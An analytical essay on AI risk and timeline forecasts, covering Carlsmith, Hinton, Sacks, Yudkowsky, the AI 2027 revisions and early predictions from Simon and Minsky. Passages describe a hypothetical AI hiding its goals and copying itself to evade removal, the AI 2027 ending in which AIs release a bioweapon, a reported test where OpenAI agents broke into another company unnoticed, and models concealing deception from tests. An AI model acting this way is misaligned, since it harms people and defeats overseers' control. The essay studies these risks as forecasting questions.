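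He also had doubts in the other direction. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with already shared his concern.

The premises of a prediction of catastrophe need different kinds of evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's argument as a list of separate claims, including one that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim on existing models, but no experiment on those models could establish that a failure would spread to all of humanity.

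### Early or late, dangerous or not

Since arrival and danger are separate questions, people hold every combination of answers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gives a chance above 10% that AI will kill everyone within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). (The article's summary shortens this to "this decade", which would move his deadline forward by about six years.)

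The economist Tyler Cowen said in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. Four months later, in *David Sacks is correct*, he was pleased with OpenAI's GPT-5 but thought it made extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian, look less likely. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI can invent new theories or keep improving itself without human help. He calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone.

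| | Serious chance of disaster | Little reason to expect disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Capability here or close | Hubinger, 2026 | Cowen, 2025 |
| Capability probably decades away | Carlsmith, 2021 | Klainerman, 2026 |

Klainerman is calm because he expects AI to be less capable than Cowen does. If an AI system came up with something like general relativity by itself, Klainerman would need another reason not to worry. The same news need not worry Cowen, who accepts that AI is very capable but doubts the later steps from capability to catastrophe.

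### The point of no return

A catastrophe can become unavoidable before anyone is hurt. The **point of no return** is the moment after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe. A ship heading for rocks passes that point when it is too close to turn away, though the passengers feel nothing until the ship hits.

With AI, the gap could last years. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals of its own might behave well long after people start using it, because seizing power too early would risk detection. It might also have copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, which would make it very hard to remove. In the gradual case that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the point of no return would come when people lost the last realistic way to take decisions back, perhaps while they were still getting richer.

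Suppose people irreversibly lose control of an AI in 2029, and it does nothing openly hostile until 2034. A prediction that AI would kill most people by 2030 would be false, while a prediction that people would lose control by 2030 would be true, although nobody would know that in 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the second kind of claim when he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

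The idea can also become an excuse, because anyone whose date has passed can claim that humanity is already doomed and hasn't noticed. A forecaster who uses it should name in advance a sign that people could see at the time, such as copies of a system running outside its developer's control that engineers have tried and failed to shut down.

### Hinton and the radiologists

When people discuss jobs, they also confuse what AI can do with what follows from it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

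His remark combines a forecast of capability with advice that depends on how that capability affects jobs. The capability had not arrived by his first date, 2021. By then AI programs had matched radiologists in published tests of single tasks, such as spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray, but none could read the full range of scans that a radiologist reads. His ten-year date falls in late 2026.

The advice was bad, because hospitals kept hiring radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

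Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Faster reading can also increase demand: if AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and doctors order twice as many scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. The growing number of radiologists is therefore the wrong evidence for critics to use to show that Hinton overrated AI. They should compare the programs with radiologists on the same scans. Even if a program did better than radiologists in that comparison tomorrow, that would not show that Hinton was right in 2016 to advise people to stop training radiologists.

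Hinton has since put a timeframe on catastrophe too, with much less confidence. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His mistake about radiologists is a reason to distrust his sense of timing, but it is little help in judging whether 10% is too high.

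### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, posted on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He wrote that they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. His main point, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, was that one model was now unlikely to dominate the others. But the post also makes claims about the speed of progress and about catastrophe, and his evidence supports them to very different degrees.

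Sacks's argument was strongest on concentration. He counted five large American companies competing at the frontier, with similar scores and a lead that changed often, which was good evidence against the view that one company had already pulled far ahead. He acknowledged that this could change.

Sacks argued that companies could not keep overtaking each other if one of them had achieved rapid take-off. That is a fair argument that take-off had not happened by August 2025, but the worried forecasters did not expect it by then either. The AI Futures Project's scenario had put it in 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Companies still overtaking each other in August 2025 was therefore about as likely on the forecasters' view as on Sacks's.

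By 2025, AI systems had spent years between being almost useless at intellectual work and being able to overpower humanity. This counts against an older view, associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI would go from one to the other within months or less.

The post offered much less evidence about catastrophe. Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them and check their work. This described the products of 2025, but the catastrophe predictions concerned later systems. Carlsmith had written four years earlier that serious risk did not require fast take-off, one dominant developer or self-improving AI, so Sacks could be right about speed and concentration without refuting Carlsmith.

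Competition may increase some of the danger. More developers mean a greater chance that one is reckless, and Carlsmith argues that rivalry can push careful companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Sacks's five companies will therefore worry someone who fears a race to release unsafe systems, even though they reassure someone who fears that a single company or government will control everything.

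In the summer of 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another AI company during a test. Insider.gr reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know. People had given the agents their task, so Sacks could still say that AI does not choose its own objectives. But nobody had told the agents to commit a crime, and the break-in is evidence against his view that models need a person to guide and check each step. It is relevant to the third step of the chain, harmful behavior, and to the failure of OpenAI's defences. The harm was not irreversible, and the incident is hardly evidence about take-off.

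Sacks also called predictions of mass job loss overhyped. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, contrasted this with a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, and it doesn't bear on whether AI will cause extinction.

### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

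Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a conditional prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, it will kill everyone. The prediction doesn't cover when, or whether, anyone will build it.

Yudkowsky has deliberately avoided giving dates. He wrote that he considers naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and worries that turning his intuitions into probabilities would make them worse. But he conceded that his behavior seems to reveal a median "well before 2050". That is a rough timeline forecast, and it will have been too early if 2050 comes without superhuman AI.

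Critics object that nobody can test the book's claim. Humanity's survival doesn't count against it until someone builds superhuman AI, and if the claim is true, nobody will be left to confirm it. The authors could also say that any AI that turned out to be harmless wasn't really superhuman.

This objection is partly mistaken, because a claim with no date can still be false. "Anyone who eats this mushroom will die" has no date, but it is false if someone eats the mushroom and survives. Similarly, the prediction that superhuman AI would kill everyone would be false if people built clearly superhuman AI with present methods and lived alongside it for decades. Humanity may get only one trial of the AI prediction, so it is important to write down beforehand what counts as superhuman and how long people would have to survive.

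The reasons behind the claim can be tested sooner than the claim itself. According to International Business Times, the book argues that the goals developers train into a system will stop mattering once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect a neural network's plans. Researchers can look for early signs of both problems in weaker systems.

Such tests only help if good results count too. Suppose researchers have an 80% chance of catching weaker models in serious deception if present methods are going to fail, and a 40% chance if they are going to work. Catching it doubles the odds of failure (80/40), so finding none must cut the original odds to a third (20/60). Carlsmith warns that more capable systems will be better at hiding bad behavior, so a clean test should count for less. But someone who would treat a clean test as proof that a model is hiding its deception can't also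 claim that catching deception supports their prediction.

### A bet on the end of the world

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so when the economist Bryan Caplan bet against Yudkowsky in 2017, he paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

This makes the bet a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives. If he values $100 of spending in 2017 as much as $100 of equal purchasing power in 2030, he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. But repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have borrowed at a higher rate, on a credit card for example, should accept the terms even if certain that the world will survive. So we can't infer Yudkowsky's probability of doom from his taking the bet.

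Larger stakes wouldn't fix this. A lender would want security for a large loan, and the borrower gains only by spending the money before the world ends, which leaves less to repay it with. If Caplan wins, that will show that AI didn't end the world by 2030. But if nobody has built superhuman AI by then, the result won't test the book's conditional claim. Two people who disagree about catastrophe would do better to bet on an earlier step in the predicted chain of events, which both expect to be alive to see.

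### Asking researchers about extremely bad outcomes

Surveys avoid the problem of payment, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will someday exist, and to divide 100% among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions. These covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone.

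| What researchers estimated | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | None | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Two of these results make little sense as probabilities. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind, yet its median and mean are higher. And assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists ought to raise the estimate of disaster, but the question that makes this assumption has the lowest mean. Perhaps respondents assigned a lower probability to disaster when they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

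The 100-year time limit made little difference. Either researchers think most of the danger falls within a century, or many ignored the limit. Either way, these numbers can't be compared directly with Hinton's or Hubinger's, which cover a single decade.

Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to numbers, but it's still hard to give much weight to the difference between estimates of 5% and 10%.

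In the latest survey, from December 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The spread of answers is more informative. A quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to a chart in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

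Other surveys ask about milder outcomes. Müller and Bostrom (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that the experts they surveyed more than a decade ago gave about a one-in-three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic in that survey, and Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion by the figures Carlsmith uses.

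The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, ten times the researchers' 2023 median on a similar question. People who go to a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led the audience to imagine AI development with nobody holding it back.

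Estimates of the chance of catastrophe can depend heavily on how people expect others to respond to the danger. When the 272 experts imagined that governments and companies took practical precautions, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. Capability forecasts depend on such choices too, but a warning of catastrophe is meant to change them, and it can turn out false because people listened. A reader of Hanania's article argues that some optimists are probably counting on governments to restrict AI. Their low estimates are not an argument against regulation, because those estimates would be higher without it.

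## How published dates are misread, and when changing a date is legitimate

Press coverage of AI 2027 confused modes with medians, one forecaster's settings with another's views, and the arrival of powerful AI with the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. By January 2026, several newspapers were reporting that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his forecast for the destruction of humanity. He had in fact pushed back his forecast for AGI, and by less than most of the articles implied.

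### What the authors believed in April 2025

In the story, AI comes close to doing all of a leading company's coding in early 2027, passes human level around the middle of that year, and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by February 2025. The team kept the story's dates because, as Eli Lifland told AXRP, shifting them by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and practically everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

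| Whose date | Threshold | Date as of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's mode | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's median | AGI, intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Lifland's median | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland's median | AGI | 2031 |
| Other members' medians | Intelligence explosion | Later in the 2020s or early 2030s |

An intelligence explosion is AI improving AI at an accelerating rate. A superhuman coder does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. AGI here means what the group calls "top-expert-dominating AI".

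Lifland's date for a superhuman coder was later than the medians of 2027 and 2028 that two versions of his models gave. He added time because the models might be wrong in ways he hadn't noticed.

All of this was public. Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms (2025) wrote that almost nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as in the story. One contributor replied that their median for AGI was in the second half of 2028, but that the story's progression was close to the most likely one.

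### What the newspapers reported

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model and a website showing the dates the model produced. The Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post published articles about the group's dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published their corrections on January 27, 2026, according to a copy of the AI Futures Project's post.

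The AI Futures Project says the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror wrongly implied that the group had been confident that some milestone, such as AGI, would be reached in 2027.

All the publications except Inc also compared the old modal year with a date from the new model. These four attributed the website's dates to Kokotajlo, though the site was showing a run with Lifland's settings, as noted in its top-left corner. The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median.

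The apparent delay depends heavily on the comparison chosen. In the table, a year given without a month means the middle of that year, which is how the group usually treats it.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI median with his AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with his AGI median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
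| Kokotajlo's mode with the model's date for superintelligence on Lifland's settings | 2027 | July 2034 | About 7 years |

Only the first row compares the same person's answers to the same question.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the period after an automated coder arrives differ most in how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo sets this rate at 3.0 and Lifland sets it at 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's model lengthens the gap between an automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years, according to a comment by Lifland on the AI Futures Project's site.

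The website's dates weren't exactly Lifland's forecast either. His own median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's output, and his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier.

The displayed run set every input to its median value, and such a run can produce a date far from the median date. Suppose AI has to overcome two independent obstacles, each with a 50% chance of being gone by 2030. A run with both inputs at their medians gives 2030, but the chance that both obstacles are gone by then is only 25%, so the median date is later.

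The headlines made a worse mistake by attaching the dates to extinction. Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". Even in the story, humanity survives 2027. Most people live in one of its two endings, and in the other the AIs wait until they can survive without people, then kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030.

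Kokotajlo's date for AGI also moved separately from his opinion of the danger. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked how his probability of doom had changed over the same period, he replied that he didn't track it closely. He thought the news from politics had been mostly bad and the news from technical research good on average, and that the two roughly cancelled out.

The group wrote to each publication's contact address. One answered and denied that anything in its article was wrong. The group then changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

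But the critics have a fair point about the title. Someone who has seen only the words "AI 2027" can't know that 2027 is the year one man considered most likely, or which threshold it refers to. Some readers complained at the time that the title would attract attention in 2025 at the expense of credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo used "What superintelligence looks like" as an unofficial subtitle. As the main title, it would have caused much less trouble but probably attracted fewer readers.

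The authors accept part of the blame, acknowledging that they had not prominently reported their old medians or their new mode. Lifland thinks they perhaps should have made it clearer that the story was faster than they expected, but he worried that readers unused to caveats would trust the authors less if there were too many. That worry is understandable, but readers who learn of the uncertainty only when the date slips will probably take it for an excuse.

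### Eight years of changing dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their past AGI medians, which few forecasters do. The April 2026 entries below are based on the group's statement that both medians shifted earlier by about 1.5 years.

| When | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
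| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The first three entries for Kokotajlo are less reliable than the rest. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The medians of 2070 and 2050 are later guesses at what those answers implied. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the *point of no return* would come by 2030, which is a claim about catastrophe as well as capability. Part of the apparent 20-year jump during 2020 may therefore come from the change of question.

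In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained why the group's dates had become earlier again. METR's measurements showed AI's time horizon growing faster than before, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year (at an 80% success rate).

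The lower requirement is a matter of judgement, but it probably accounts for less than half of the change in the date. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. The whole change was about a year and a half, so the rest must have come mainly from the faster trend.

Forecast dates for the automated coder are easy to confuse with those for AGI. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Someone who compared Kokotajlo's January date for AGI with his April date for the automated coder would think his forecast had moved by two and a half years.

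According to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, the next update came out on August 16. It moved the dates slightly earlier again. The group had added two more ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs for each, and the group acknowledged that it might have subconsciously picked ones that confirmed its existing views.

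Other forecasters' dates have changed too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individuals instead of group averages, because an average can move when different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind. The AI Impacts surveys have this weakness, since a different group of people answers each one.

### Why a median moves when nothing happens

A rational forecaster can't expect her probability for an event to rise or fall, because it must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she gives an event a 30% chance today, and a report due tomorrow will move her either up to 60% or down to 10%. She must think there is a 40% chance that she will move up, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If she thought that was more likely, her probability should already be above 30%.

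The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but not to a median date, which should usually get later as time passes without AGI.

The invented forecast gives an 8% chance that the event happens in 2026 and a 52% chance that it happens by the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without it, the 52% falls to 44/92, or about 48%, and the median moves past the end of 2030. The forecaster knew from the start that this was 92% likely. If the event does happen in 2026, the probability rises to 100%. The expected probability is therefore still 52% (0.92 × 47.8% + 0.08 × 100%), even though the median was very likely to get later.

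A forecaster can keep moving a date later without making an error or learning anything about the hazard rate. Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate, with a 12.9% chance of happening in each year that begins without it. The chance of five years passing without the event is 0.871⁵, or about 50%, so the median date is five years away. If the event still hasn't happened a year later, or ten years later, the median is still five years away. After ten years, the forecaster has therefore moved the date by a decade.

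A bad forecaster can also keep saying "five years". If this forecast is right, there is a 25% chance that ten years pass without the predicted event, and about a 6% chance that twenty do. Anyone who started out unsure of the hazard rate should lower their estimate as such years accumulate, and the median date will then move later by more than a year each year. If the hazard rate rises over time, for instance because AI is steadily approaching the threshold, the median date moves later more slowly.

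Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, although a constant hazard rate would have pushed it back by about two years. He may have expected the danger period to come at a particular time, or he may have concluded from two years of news that AI was moving faster than he had thought. In February 2025 he moved the median to 2028, mainly because of an argument from Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work.

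Between February 2025 and January 2026, the median moved about two and a half years later. At a constant hazard rate, it would have moved only eleven months later over that period, so the other year and a half needs a reason. Kokotajlo gave one in November 2025, when he said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

By April 2026, new evidence on coding had roughly cancelled that extra year and a half. His median had moved from 2028 to about mid-2029 in fourteen months, close to the shift that the passage of time alone would have produced. Either he received two real pieces of evidence that pointed in opposite directions, or he overreacted to the first and later had to correct his forecast.

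### A test for excessive revision

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a rational forecaster's probabilities should move. For a series of probabilities given to one event,

expected sum of (new p − old p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p), where p is the probability, measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero once the answer is known. On average, a fall in uncertainty should match the movement in beliefs.

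If a forecast has no drift, the average squared change in its probability equals the average fall in its uncertainty. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. No drift means that q averages to p, so (q − p)² averages to the average of q² minus p². The fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), which equals (p − q) + (q² − p²). Since p − q averages to zero, the fall also averages to the average of q² minus p². Adding up the steps extends the result to a whole series.

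Suppose two forecasters give yearly probabilities that an AI will pass some test by the end of 2029, and it does.

| | Steady forecaster | Jumpy forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 40% | 40% |
| Start of 2027 | 50% | 70% |
| Start of 2028 | 70% | 30% |
| Start of 2029 | 90% | 80% |
| Outcome | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Fall in p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The squares of the jumpy forecaster's changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.04. They add up to more than twice the uncertainty they removed. The steady forecaster moved less than half as much as expected, so she may have been too slow to react.

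One series proves little, because the equality holds only on average and an honest forecaster can get a run of contradictory news. Over many questions, though, a total well above the fall in uncertainty is evidence of overreacting to news, and one well below it suggests updating too slowly.

Repeated swings in a forecast soon become suspicious. A rational forecaster at 20% can give at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%, because two-thirds of 30% is 20%. Once at 30%, the chance of ever falling back to 20% is at most seven-eighths. The chance of ten swings from 20% to 30% and back is therefore less than 0.5%.

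The formula requires the probability of the same event by the same deadline at every update, but most AI forecasters publish medians instead. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of the point of no return by 2030. In January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by December 2030. If we treat these as the same event and guess that he gave it a 70% chance by 2030 when his median was 2027, then going from 50% to 70% and back adds 0.08 of movement, while his uncertainty after five years is the same as at the start. This is mildly suspicious, but it depends on a guess and on ignoring the change of threshold.

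### Carlsmith on predictable worry

In 2023, Joseph Carlsmith applied the no-drift rule to fear of AI. He noticed that each impressive new model, such as GPT-4, made many people more worried about an AI catastrophe. That makes sense for people who hadn't expected such a good model. But people who already expect AI to keep improving can anticipate at least some of what will frighten them, and Carlsmith argued that they should worry about it now.

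He accepted that a belief can be more likely to move one way than the other. One of his examples concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be alarmingly clever, and that the chance of doom is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their chance of doom today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). That estimate has an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out.

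A forecaster should see at most a 50% chance that their own probability will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. Many people who dismiss the risk would probably not claim to be that sure.

Carlsmith raised his own estimate from about 5% in 2021 to over 10% in 2022. He blames this pattern partly on gut feeling. When he first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He later accepted the argument intellectually but still couldn't picture the danger. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing that trenches are unpleasant and are still shocked when they arrive.

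But a gut feeling can be right. Carlsmith once thought that an argument might deserve more suspicion if his gut wasn't convinced, and he still treats the feeling as a useful signal. His own argument also has less force for someone like Tyler Cowen, who doubts the later steps to catastrophe. If Cowen doesn't expect better models to worry him, Carlsmith's argument gives him no reason to worry now.

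The same reasoning applies to dates. A forecaster with a median of 2045 who fully expects next year's models to bring it down to 2035 should move most of the way now. Carlsmith adds that nobody should stick to an old number just to look consistent, and that someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% today should simply admit the mistake.

### Moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what would count as success on a forecast already made. Critics often accuse forecasters of this when they change a date, but a new date alone doesn't change the old forecast, which anyone can still score. The charge would be fair if Kokotajlo said in 2028 that "AI 2027" had only ever meant good coding assistants.

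Two of the AI Futures Project's changes could have a similar effect on a careless reader. The group's recent updates use the automated coder, a somewhat easier threshold than the superhuman coder it forecast in April 2025, so comparing the old date with a new one makes the delay look shorter than it is. In August 2026 the group also added a no-slowdown condition, so a slowdown would now excuse a miss that might have counted against an earlier forecast. The group announced both changes, and neither alters what it said in 2025.

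An honest revision should identify the new evidence behind it. "Progress has been slower than I expected" is a good reason if the forecaster had written down what to expect. A forecaster who was vague can give the same reason whatever happens. AI 2027 set out its expectations in unusual detail, and the group behind it has since compared events with the story and used the result to adjust its dates.

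It also helps if revisions go both ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that they merely push back a failed prophecy. But a forecaster who followed the mood of the moment could also move both ways, and the longer record gives some grounds for suspicion. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's AGI median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, all five would have gone the same way only about 6% of the time. The true chance of five moves earlier was probably even lower, because a median tends to get later as time passes without AGI. He may well have been reacting too slowly to the evidence.

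Lifland has described the reasons he remembers for changing his forecast. In July 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of exam questions from many subjects. In 2021 he had discounted the views of people who worked on AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. By mid-2024 his median was 25 years earlier, and he attributes the latest three-year change at least partly to spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Those people may know something that others don't, but if he had already taken their opinions into account, hearing them more often gave him no new evidence.

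Forecasters could make their revisions much easier to check by repeating one probability in every update, such as the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028, with the threshold and conditions unchanged. Readers wouldn't have to work out whether a new median reflected new evidence or just another year without the predicted event. After enough updates on enough questions, they could also apply Augenblick and Rabin's test.

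## How dated predictions made from the 1950s to 2020 turned out

Kokotajlo's recorded forecasts cover only eight years. Researchers have been predicting dates for AI since the 1950s, and the most famous early dates passed decades ago.

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020).

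| Prediction for November 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer "will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules exclude computers | False. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | False |
| A computer "will write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Unclear, because it depends on the critics |
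| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | False |

Chess took 40 years instead of the ten that Simon and Newell predicted. They had little evidence for their forecast, as they admitted. They had helped write a program that proved theorems, and they knew of several computers that could play chess at a basic level.

Winning at chess also meant less than many people had expected, because Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. Early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence, according to a history of the field cited by Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy.

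Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Machines clearly could not do this by 1980, or by 1985, the deadline if the prediction is dated to 1965.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still operate and leave the typing to him. Simon also distinguished between what machines would be able to do and what it would be economical to have them do. The context makes his forecast about employment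 more modest, but not his claim about capability.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may not have made the remark that people most often quote from him. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Nobody had built one by then. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later said the journalist, Brad Darrach, had made it up.

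Darrach was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed the robot Shakey could explore the moon by itself for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers he visited, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

It is fairer to judge Minsky by what he wrote himself. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction came due by 1997 and was wrong. He later recalled sharing a colleague's view that it would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981.

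The mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges, but they were still too early. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain", if it came within a century, would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that intelligent machines would drive explosive progress in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 16 years later in eight years, whereas at a constant hazard rate it would have moved only eight.

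### How common the optimism was

Most early AI researchers published no dated predictions. In the oldest survey Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% chose within 20 years, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, so about three-fifths of respondents were too optimistic, but the largest group was right.

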